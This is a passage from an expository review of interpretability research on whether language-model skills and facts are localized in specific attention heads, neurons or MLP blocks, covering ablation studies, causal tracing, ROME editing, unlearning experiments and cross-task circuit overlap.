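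The table has no column for math because the unaltered model got none of the GSM8K problems right, so its score could not fall. This is a problem for the paper's most prominent result, the 96.42% overlap, which comes from a model that showed no mathematical skill in these tests.

Training produced similar results. When Huang and colleagues trained only the GSM8K neurons on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 25 points on that dataset and 22 on MetaMath. Training the same number of random neurons added just 5 and 3 points. However, training the Emotion neurons on the Emotion dataset raised accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points, and practice at recognizing emotions seems unlikely to teach arithmetic. Huang and colleagues list multiple choice among the abilities their GSM8K test requires. If the questions had four options, guessing would give 25% accuracy, so the model may simply have learned to pick an option.

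The experiments support the averaging argument, since a search over many examples gives a stable answer, but they don't establish that this answer is a skill. To establish that, a researcher needs to take a model that has the skill, remove the skill by ablation, and check that the model keeps its other abilities.

### Switching off random sets of heads

Bair and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, provide all three. They looked for attention heads instead of neurons, and they measured the effects of ablation directly instead of estimating them from gradients. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one separately would take 1,024 evaluations. They needed far fewer:

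1. Take about 100 examples that test the skill.
2. Set the outputs of a small random set of heads to zero and measure the model's accuracy on those examples. For math in Llama-3.1-8B, each set contained 2% of the heads, or about 20.
3. Repeat this with different sets, usually 100 or 200 times, spreading the heads evenly over the sets so that each head is off at least once.
4. Fit a regression that estimates how much each head's absence changes accuracy.
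5. Switch off the five heads with the most harmful estimated absences, then test the model on the full dataset and on unrelated tests.

Let $y_i$ be the accuracy in run $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if head $j$ was off in that run and 0 if it was on. The regression chooses a baseline $\beta_0$ and an effect $\beta_j$ for every head to minimize

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

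where $m$ is the number of runs. The first term measures how badly the estimated effects fit the observed accuracies. The second adds up the sizes of the effects, and $\lambda$, which Bair and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how much weight that sum has.

The second term, the penalty, makes 100 runs enough because it favors combinations in which most effects are exactly zero. Without it, countless combinations of the 1,024 unknown effects would fit the 100 accuracies perfectly. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 50% in a run without heads 4 and 9, falls again in a run without heads 4 and 17, and stays at 80% in a run without heads 9 and 17. The simplest explanation is that only head 4 matters. Engineers call this approach compressed sensing, and it works when only a few components matter. If a skill depended a little on every head, there would be no simple explanation to find.

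The regression did nearly as well as a much slower search. It needed 100 evaluations to find five attention heads whose removal lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 48.4 points. The slower search, which repeatedly removed whichever remaining head did the most damage, took 5,120 evaluations and lowered accuracy by 55.4 points.

The main results, averaged over three repetitions, cover six models and four skills. Each cell gives the points lost on the skill and, in parentheses, the points lost on general tests.

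| Model | Math (GSM8K) | Code (MBPP) | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 (1.0) | 11.7 (0.7) | 80.0 (0.5) | 18.3 (2.7) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 (1.3) | 10.4 (1.0) | 36.0 (1.2) | 20.1 (0.7) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 (1.0) | 6.9 (1.2) | 73.0 (1.5) | 32.7 (0.5) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.3 (0.2) | 36.0 (2.2) | 32.6 (1.4) | 30.1 (2.6) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.5 (1.0) | 34.9 (3.7) | 61.2 (0.3) | 27.7 (3.6) |
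| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.7 (0.7) | 49.0 (1.8) | 21.8 (0.1) | 17.4 (0.6) |

In the strongest result for math, removing five of Qwen-2.5-7B's 784 attention heads cut the share of GSM8K problems it solved from 82.6% to 22.1%, but lowered its score on general tests by only one point. Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 6 points, so the choice of heads matters a great deal.

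The results for code and rhyming are weaker in several models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 58.4% to 46.7% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, so it kept four-fifths of its original success rate. A similar reduction in a model's ability to write exploits would achieve very little. The swearing figures are rough because they come from counting swear words in the answers to 12 prompts, and in two of the Qwen models the results varied by about 30 points between repetitions.

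Some of the heads matter for a skill, not just for one dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads found with GSM8K lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, and removing those found with arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37.2 points. GSM8K uses word problems and the arithmetic test uses bare sums, so a shared format can't easily explain this. But in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the GSM8K heads lowered accuracy on arithmetic only from 51.7% to 49.7%.

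Bair and colleagues suggest that larger models localize skills more strongly, but their table only partly supports this. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost far fewer points on math than the model half its size. In the Llama family, larger models lost more points but a smaller share of their original accuracy. On GSM8K, the largest model lost 52% of its original accuracy, the middle one 62% and the smallest 69%.

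Another limit is that the general tests cover only common sense, yes-or-no questions about a passage, school science and academic knowledge. A drop of one point on them is good evidence that the model still works, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a related skill, such as reading a table of prices or writing a program that handles numbers.

Regressions of this type also have a known weakness. When many neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily, so a short list of neurons doesn't mean that only those neurons matter. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study that used such a regression to select neurons whose activations predict when a model will answer falsely. The selected neurons did predict false answers, and suppressing them had a small effect that suppressing random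 neurons did not have. But 19 of the 22 selected neurons were closely correlated with neurons that the regression had left out, and refitting it on resampled data gave sets with an average overlap of 45% to 69%, depending on the dataset.

Bair and colleagues mostly avoid the problem of activations rising and falling together because they switch off heads at random. They also confirm the result by removing the selected heads. But with 100 runs and 2% of heads off in each, any given head is off only about twice, and the method can't distinguish between two heads that happen to be off in the same runs. For math in Llama-3.1-8B, only two of the five heads turn up reliably across search methods, though those two alone account for a loss of 35 points.

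### Universal heads and hazardous knowledge

Bair and colleagues also found heads that they had to discard. They call these universal heads because many tasks depend on them. Most are in the first or second layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off one head in the second layer, L1H29 (the labels count from zero), lowered math accuracy by 81.3 points, code by 63.4 and general tests by 37.9. On GSM8K, the altered model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning over and over. On MBPP, it answered every exercise with a function that checks whether a number is prime.

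Head L1H29 is a real counterpart of the invented early MLP block, and Bair and colleagues could exclude it because they had also tested other tasks. The search finds important heads easily, but a developer needs those extra tests to learn which heads can be removed without hurting the model's performance on other tasks.

The method did much worse on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top five heads for each subject lowered the score by 0.5 points in biology, 3.2 in chemistry and 2.6 in cybersecurity. The heads for different subjects also overlapped. None of the search methods Bair and colleagues tried produced a large drop.

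In the two smaller Llama models, switching off one head was enough to produce a large drop, but the drop didn't show that hazardous knowledge had been removed. Switching off L0H14, a head in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B, lowered scores to about 25%, or chance, on all three WMDP subjects and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge from law to physics. Math, code and most other tests barely changed. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head serves knowledge questions in a multiple-choice format. A developer who checked only WMDP would think the hazardous knowledge was gone, when the model had probably just lost the ability to handle that format.

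In the 8B model, Bair and colleagues found a clear trace of math, which is a procedure, but almost none of WMDP, which tests a large collection of separate facts. This contrast appears to favor the view that skills are easier to find than facts, but the researchers searched only attention heads. If a model stores facts mainly in its MLP blocks, a search of the heads would miss them however compactly it stored them.

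### What the two math heads do

Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for most of the damage to math in Llama-3.1-8B. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already explained what they do in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied Llama-3-8B, the previous release of the same design, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and found that L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second, and a third head, L2H2, to the operator. Each head copies the information it attends to to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce the answer.

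None of these heads does the subtraction. When Nikankin and colleagues blocked the heads from passing on anything except information about the single token each attends to, the model's arithmetic was as accurate as before. They also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the residual stream at every layer and position. These succeeded only at the last position from layer 16 onward, where the MLP blocks do most of the computation. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) reports a similar division, in which heads attend to numbers and operators and MLP blocks start processing the numbers at layer 17.

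This supports an objection to stronger interpretations of the result. A general-audience summary of Bair and colleagues' paper says that five heads "can be responsible for" a model's ability to do math. But disconnecting a calculator's keypad would stop it from adding, even though the keypad doesn't do the addition. The search may similarly have found where the model fetches the numbers, a step it needs for math, rather than where it calculates. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* gives a more general warning, with an example in which changing a model at a supposed location has the expected effect even though the behavior isn't located there. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, also cautions that identifying a component doesn't explain the mechanism behind a behavior.

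The heads are necessary for math but not sufficient. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a candidate circuit was sufficient by replacing the output of each component outside it with that component's average. For addition, subtraction and division, six heads preserved about 97% of the model's performance, but only together with all the MLP blocks. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90%.

A developer who only wants to disable a skill needs to find one part that other tasks don't use, and it doesn't matter whether that part calculates or fetches numbers. It is unclear how rarely other tasks use these two heads, because the general tests rarely require a model to fetch numbers from a text, as it must when comparing dates, reading an invoice or checking a dose.

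The calculation itself looks much less compact. Nikankin and colleagues found that it takes about 200 neurons in each of the later MLP blocks, some 3,200 in all. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One becomes active in subtraction when the answer is between 150 and 180, and others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. Each makes the right answer slightly more probable, and together they usually make it the most probable. Removing all the neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. Accuracy did not fall further because the other rules still pointed to the right answer. The neurons also differ between operations, and on average any two operations shared 54% of their combined neurons.

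These neurons violate the assumption that a component contributes about equally to every example. L16H21 fetches the first number, which matters for every problem with two numbers, so it stands out however the researcher samples them. But the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 applies to only about one in eleven subtractions of numbers up to 300 (leaving out negative answers), so its average effect is about an eleventh of its effect where it applies. A search that averages over a dataset will therefore tend to find the steps that every problem requires before it finds the neurons that work out the answers.

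## Whether single facts are stored in one place

People who argue about locating skills usually compare them with single facts, which many researchers have assumed are compact and easy to find. Huang and colleagues' tests on rewritten facts cast some doubt on that assumption. If a fact doesn't have one location either, saying that a skill is harder to locate than a fact may not mean much.

### How researchers came to think of facts as local

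Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. They used 27,738 facts, each in about nine wordings, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each wording, they scored BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons with integrated gradients and kept those with more than a fifth of the top neuron's score. They then kept only the neurons that recurred across most wordings of the fact.

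An average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact remained. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, while zeroing a similar number of highly active neurons lowered it by only 1.5%. But the number of knowledge neurons is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cutoff for recurrence until the average fell between two and five. A 29% drop also leaves most of the probability in place, so an answer that started at 0.50 would still have about 0.35.

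Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which looks for the tokens and layers that carry a fact toward the answer. For the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Run the sentence normally and save the vector that each layer produces for each token. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
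2. Run the sentence again, but add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer, put back the vector saved in step 1. Let the later layers continue as usual and see how much of the probability returns.
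4. Do the same for every other token and layer.

Hase and colleagues express the result as the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring one vector brought "Seattle" back up to 0.46, the score would be about one half.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP blocks accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did. They therefore proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has processed its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.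 *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in all four models it covers.

Meng and colleagues then built ROME to test their proposal. ROME treats one weight matrix $W$ in an MLP block as a memory. The matrix receives a vector $k_*$ that identifies the subject, and it should return a vector $v_*$ that carries the fact. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds a $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then replaces $W$ with

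$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C$ summarizes the inputs that the matrix usually receives. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For another subject with vector $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^T k$, and including $C$ keeps the overall disturbance to other memories small.

After edits with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer to 99.8% of 10,000 test questions. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, and they did not conclude that ROME had found the place where the model kept each fact.

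### Tracing doesn't show where to edit

If a model stores a fact in one layer, editing that layer should work better than editing others. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers to replace the right answer with a false one. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise.

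Tracing scores were almost useless for predicting whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%. Many facts also had their strongest tracing scores outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method make their edits.

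Tracing had very little variation to explain in ROME's results, because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, one of which was to erase a fact by making the true answer less probable. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much of it unexplained, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

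The structure of a transformer may explain this, because every layer adds to the residual stream and a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh the additions of several others. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

I think of this as weakening the evidence for local storage more than as evidence against local storage itself.

A successful edit shows that changing one layer can override the old answer, but that answer may still come from a single layer elsewhere. Hase and colleagues also used only short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights.

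### The located neurons change with the wording

Huang and colleagues' results varied with the wording of a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring facts in language models, gives a simple example of this. Causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording.

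Chen and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with three methods of finding knowledge neurons. Their consistency score is the number of neurons that a method finds for at least two wordings of a fact, divided by the number it finds for at least one. Suppose a method finds neurons A and B for one wording, B and C for a second, and D for a third. Only B appears more than once, so the score is one out of four, or 25%.

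At the main cutoff, all three methods classed 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in Llama-3-8B. These percentages depend on the cutoff, but the scores themselves are low regardless. With Dai and colleagues' method, the average score implied by the figures is about 13% in GPT-2 and 5% in Llama-3-8B.

A low score doesn't rule out a fixed location, however. A method might find five neurons for each of nine wordings, where two store the fact and are the same every time, and the other three are errors that are different for every wording. The method would then find 29 neurons in total, and the score would be only 7%.

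Chen and colleagues' erasure experiment is better evidence. If a fact had a fixed core of neurons, removing the neurons found with one wording should also erase the fact for other wordings. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, where 1 is a perfect score. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Facts | Neurons removed | Erased for the original wording | Erased for other wordings | Unrelated facts preserved | Rise in perplexity |
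|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | From one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | From one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | From all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | From all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing a fact under one wording hardly erased it under others. Removing the neurons for every wording helped, but it doubled the model's perplexity and damaged many unrelated facts. Even for the original wording, erasure scored only about a third, so the model evidently had other ways to reach the answer.

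Chen and colleagues conclude that neurons correspond to questions more than to facts, and that attention selects which neurons to use. Many of these neurons may not store facts at all. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applies Dai and colleagues' method to 20 prompts, in one layer of 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers included Paris, Jupiter and Au. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points on average, when it should have fallen if those neurons stored the answer. The paper argues that these neurons direct the model toward a type of word. Dai and colleagues had found that facts with different relations shared almost no neurons in BERT, so the result may vary between models.

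The method also finds neurons for things that aren't facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it on a rule of English grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* The rule is that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, they found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Following the rule is a small skill, because it applies to any noun, including new ones. So a short list of neurons doesn't show that the model is recalling a fact, especially as Niu and colleagues adjusted their cutoff to get between two and five neurons.

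### Does it help to unlearn in the right place?

Current methods may not be good enough to find where facts are stored. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by deciding in advance where the facts would go.

The researchers first tested three existing localization methods. Each method chose 10% of the patterns that MLP neurons write into the residual stream, and unlearning could change only those. The model had to forget a tenth of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. In both models, a random 10% of the patterns gave a better overall balance between forgetting and retention than any of the three methods. In OLMo2-7B, the random choice scored 0.582 and the best method scored 0.542.

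In the controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues first trained a model on the authors it was supposed to remember. They then taught it the remaining authors while letting only a random 10% of the patterns change, so they knew where the new facts were stored. Finally, they tried to remove those facts by changing either the same 10% or a different 10%.

Lee and colleagues found no clear difference in how well unlearning worked when it used the right place in the model rather than the wrong one. They compared the two conditions in two models, with four unlearning methods and two measures of success, and none of the 16 differences was statistically significant. With one method in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the score was 0.619 for the right place and 0.625 for the wrong place.

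This is strong evidence that a developer can suppress a fact by changing weights other than those where the model learned it, but weaker evidence that the developer can erase it that way. When Lee and colleagues changed the wrong 10%, they didn't change the weights where the model had learned the facts, so the information may still have been there. They also studied only MLP blocks, and they acknowledge that facts learned in ordinary training may behave differently from facts confined to a chosen region.

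Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested whether unlearned facts could come back. They taught models the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own random 5% of the weights, drawn from most of the model. Existing unlearning methods barely targeted the right weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of them scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. A simple method that could change only the correct weights scored 0.915.

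The researchers then retrained the models on other people's details and repeatedly prompted them for the details they had been trained to forget. Models in which the unlearning had targeted the right place produced the fewest email addresses, but for numerical details the best existing method was equally effective. The main comparison was between different unlearning methods and didn't include the simple method applied to random weights, so some of the advantage may have come from the method rather than the location. The two papers are still compatible, because the location of an edit may matter little for a model's answers immediately afterward and more for how easily the fact returns.

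### Lookup layers and neurons for names

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit with facts that models had learned in ordinary training. They argue that causal tracing tends to find the parts that extract an answer and put it into words. Many facts share those parts, and changing them leaves the fact itself in the model. A search for arithmetic has much the same problem when it finds the heads that fetch numbers instead of the neurons that add them.

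To find where the lookup happens, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the MLP blocks in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. They then retrained only those blocks so that the model would give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes and still give the right one for everyone else. For comparison, they made the same edits in components chosen by causal tracing and in randomly chosen ones.

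Next they retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the affected athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, but those edited in the lookup layers recovered only about 20%. After the tracing-based edits, classifiers could still identify almost every athlete's original sport from the early layers.

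The comparison of relearning comes from this one sports task, because relearning in the other tasks was either too easy or too hard to distinguish the methods. But the result shows that Hase and colleagues' finding about causal tracing needn't apply to every way of locating facts.

However, Guo and colleagues located a group of layers that looks up sports for athletes in general, and didn't find a separate place for each athlete. Their training procedure separated one athlete from another by penalizing the model for forgetting the others.

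The best evidence for something more compact comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched for neurons that respond to one person, place or organization, whatever the prompt asks about it. For each name they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and gave every MLP neuron the score

$$\frac{\text{mean}(z)^2}{\text{standard deviation}(z)}$$

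where $z$ is how far the neuron's activation is above or below its usual level. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. If its response were less steady, with a standard deviation of 5, it would score only 20.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the 200 names. Barack Obama's top neuron also ranked first for most misspellings of his name. Multiplying that neuron's activation by −3 lowered the model's score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind.

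Yona and colleagues also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X" and turning on the neuron for the missing name. For questions the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five guesses 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they turned on a neuron for a different name.

These results are impressive for single neurons, but the names were all well known, and the effects were weaker and less consistent in most of the other six models. The researchers used only two questions per name and chose the strength of activation separately for each one, which may have made the results look better. Multiplying an activation by −3 is also more drastic than switching a neuron off, because it pushes the model away from the name. Some neurons also aren't exclusive to one name. "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" have the same top neuron, so it may partly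 respond to the last word of the name.

Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to facts that may be spread across other parts of the model. Losing an access point makes all of those facts hard to reach, even if none has been erased.

### An association, a subject and the ability to recall

Some of the disagreement comes from using "fact" for three different targets:

| Target | What the model should lose | What it should keep |
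|---|---|---|
| One association | Who Barack Obama is married to | His birthplace, and other people's spouses |
| All facts about a subject | Obama's spouse, birthplace, party and so on | The same facts about other people |
| The general ability to recall facts | Answers from memory on any subject | The ability to use facts given in the prompt |

Yona and colleagues' neurons belong in the second row, since suppressing the Obama neuron affects answers about his birthplace as well as his marriage. ROME is closer to the second row than it appears. It changes one association, but the vector it uses to find the place in memory identifies only the subject, and it needs an extra term in its calculations to preserve the model's general representation of that subject. Niu and colleagues found that its edits also don't reliably work in reverse. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the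 model doesn't reliably answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital.

The general ability to recall facts is itself a skill. After ROME edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, the rest of the network can retrieve this false association even though it was never in the training data, so the recall mechanism must work on new associations as well as old ones. Parts of that mechanism seem to serve many facts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that helps a model name the capital of a state. Changing the neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas, in most of the examples tested.

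*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which 12 neurons matter for multiple-choice questions about capitals. Setting their activations to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing the activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, so the neurons don't seem to hold the answer to any particular question. Setting each neuron to its average activation also made little difference, which suggests that part of the 27% drop came from zero being an unnatural value for these neurons.

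Recall in general can't be easier to locate than a skill, because recall is itself a skill. The evidence also doesn't show that a single association is easier to locate, if "locate" means finding a small set of components that the fact depends on under every wording. A developer may be able to change one association with less damage than removing a skill would cause, but that could be because one association is such a small part of what a model knows. The claim is most likely to be true of all the facts about a famous subject taken together, because a single neuron can sometimes control access to them. So far, the good evidence for this comes mainly from Qwen2.5-7B.

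## Whether different tasks use the same components

The composition argument holds only if the same primitives serve many tasks. Researchers can't observe primitives directly, so they usually list the components that matter for each of several tasks and count how many appear on more than one list. The count depends heavily on component size. Whole MLP blocks appear on nearly every list, while most neurons appear on only one.

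### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani ran the most direct test. Their six tasks were:

- adding two-digit numbers
- Boolean logic, which means evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- naming the person who receives something in a sentence about two people
- finding an object's color in a passage and choosing the matching letter
- answering multiple-choice science questions from ARC Easy
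- answering harder ones from ARC Challenge

They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each task, they used 1,000 examples to find the components and another 200 to measure the effect of ablating them.

For each example, they kept the top tenth of components by attribution. A task's circuit consists of the components kept for at least half of its examples. The table gives the median of their consistency measure, reuse, and the average of their specificity measure, the specificity gap.

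| Components | Attribution method | Reuse within a task | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Heads and MLP blocks are consistent but not specific, and neurons are the reverse.

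The number of MLP blocks in the circuits explains the figures for integrated gradients on heads and MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, and its addition circuit consists of 24 MLP blocks and no heads. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so reuse is bound to be high. A model that has lost 24 of its 26 MLP blocks can do very little, and the other tasks' circuits in that model are also at least 83% MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit has 57 components, including all 28 MLP blocks. The 0.7-point gap is therefore good evidence that every task needs most of the MLP blocks, but weak evidence about anything smaller.

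Relevance patching selects more heads and fewer MLP blocks than integrated gradients. Its average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap is about 13 points. In the other three models it is close to zero. The two methods' circuits for the same task have an overlap of only 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks have an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method changes the circuit more than the choice of task does, so a single circuit doesn't reliably show where a task is located.

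The 4% reuse figure for neurons depends on the length of the lists. Each list contains a tenth of Gemma 2 2B's neurons, or nearly 24,000. If only 1,000 of them matter for a task and the rest change from example to example, reuse can't be much above 4%. List length doesn't fully explain the low figure, because neurons had much lower reuse than larger components even when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1%. But the few neurons that do recur are important. The addition circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 850 neurons, or 0.4% of the total, and switching them off completely removed the model's ability to add.

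The task about two people is an exception, because ablating its recurring neurons didn't lower accuracy. Li and Subramani found the same with sparse autoencoder features, which are activation patterns that a second network learns to pick out, ideally one per concept. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features that recurred across examples, but the right name became far less probable when they removed each example's own top features. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Averaging over many examples can therefore find the components that encode a task's format and miss the components that produce the answer.

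### Addition compared with science questions

Li and Subramani classify addition and Boolean logic as algorithmic tasks and the two ARC tests as knowledge-intensive. This is the closest their study comes to comparing skills with facts, although each ARC test covers many facts and also requires some reasoning.

Addition is the only task for which there is clear evidence of separate attention heads and MLP blocks. The researchers compared pairs of tasks, separating the components in both circuits from those in only one. This time they counted only components that appeared for every example. For the other five tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing a task's exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Removing addition's exclusive components took away 95% of the models' accuracy on addition, but also 25% of their accuracy on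 other tasks, a loss few developers would accept.

The Boolean logic results are weak evidence about whether tasks share components. The models scored between 57% and 88% on questions where guessing gets about half right, so most of them had little skill to lose, and ablating the circuit had little effect.

Addition also shares few of its recurring neurons with other tasks. In all five models and with both attribution methods, its average overlap with another task is 2% to 7%, compared with 33% to 38% for ARC Challenge. Some of ARC Challenge's overlap is with ARC Easy, which is nearly the same test, but its average would still be at least 16% without ARC Easy.

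These results don't show that skills in general have more private neurons than knowledge does. Three of the six tasks are multiple choice, so ARC's shared neurons may handle lettered options rather than science. Guessing also gets about a quarter of ARC questions right but almost no sums, so accuracy can fall further on addition. Still, if the composition argument is right, an algorithmic skill should be harder to separate than knowledge, but addition, the clearest algorithmic skill in this study, was the easiest to separate.

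### The same components with different connections

Two tasks could depend on the same MLP blocks and still send information between those blocks along different routes. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared the routes for ten tasks to find out whether language models separate grammar from reasoning and world knowledge, as some neuroscientists believe the human brain does. The tasks included making verbs agree with subjects, forming the plural of invented words, tracking which object is in which box, and naming capital cities.

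The researchers built circuits out of connections, each of which carries one component's output to a later component. They cut a connection by replacing what the earlier component contributed to the later one's input with what it contributed on an altered prompt. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when all the others were cut. On average, the circuits contained 0.71% to 3% of a model's connections, depending on the task.

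In all five models, every circuit included every MLP block, a pattern Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone". Yet the median overlap between two tasks' connections was only 0.11. Most of the connections common to all tasks ran between MLP blocks, and leaving them out lowered the median overlap to 0.10.

Circuits for related tasks overlapped more. The circuit for naming a country's capital had an overlap of 0.43 with the circuit for naming a capital's country. The arithmetic circuit, which the researchers tested only in Llama-3 8B, didn't have an especially high overlap with any other circuit, including the one for choosing a year later than a given one.

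Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. If two tasks used the same computation, one task's circuit should perform well on the other. Between two grammar-type tasks, the median circuit recovered 11% of the model's performance, and between two reasoning or knowledge tasks it recovered 14%. Across the two groups, the medians were 1% and 5%. The groups seem to differ, but even within a group, most circuits performed poorly on each other's tasks despite sharing every MLP block.

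### Heads whose output depends on the task

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six of Li and Subramani's circuits. Fourteen are MLP blocks, whose roles Li and Subramani leave to future work. The other three are attention heads, which are easier to study because a researcher can see which tokens they read from. One of them, L4H10, sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text. Many models have heads like this, known as attention sinks. Another of the three, L15H18, reads mostly from the body of the prompt. It concentrates on the digits in addition, on "true" and "false" in Boolean logic, and on the names in the sentence about two people.

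The attention head L15H18 looks a lot like a primitive, since it seems to retrieve whatever information the current task requires. But attention patterns only show where a head reads from, and the information it passes on could be quite different for each task.

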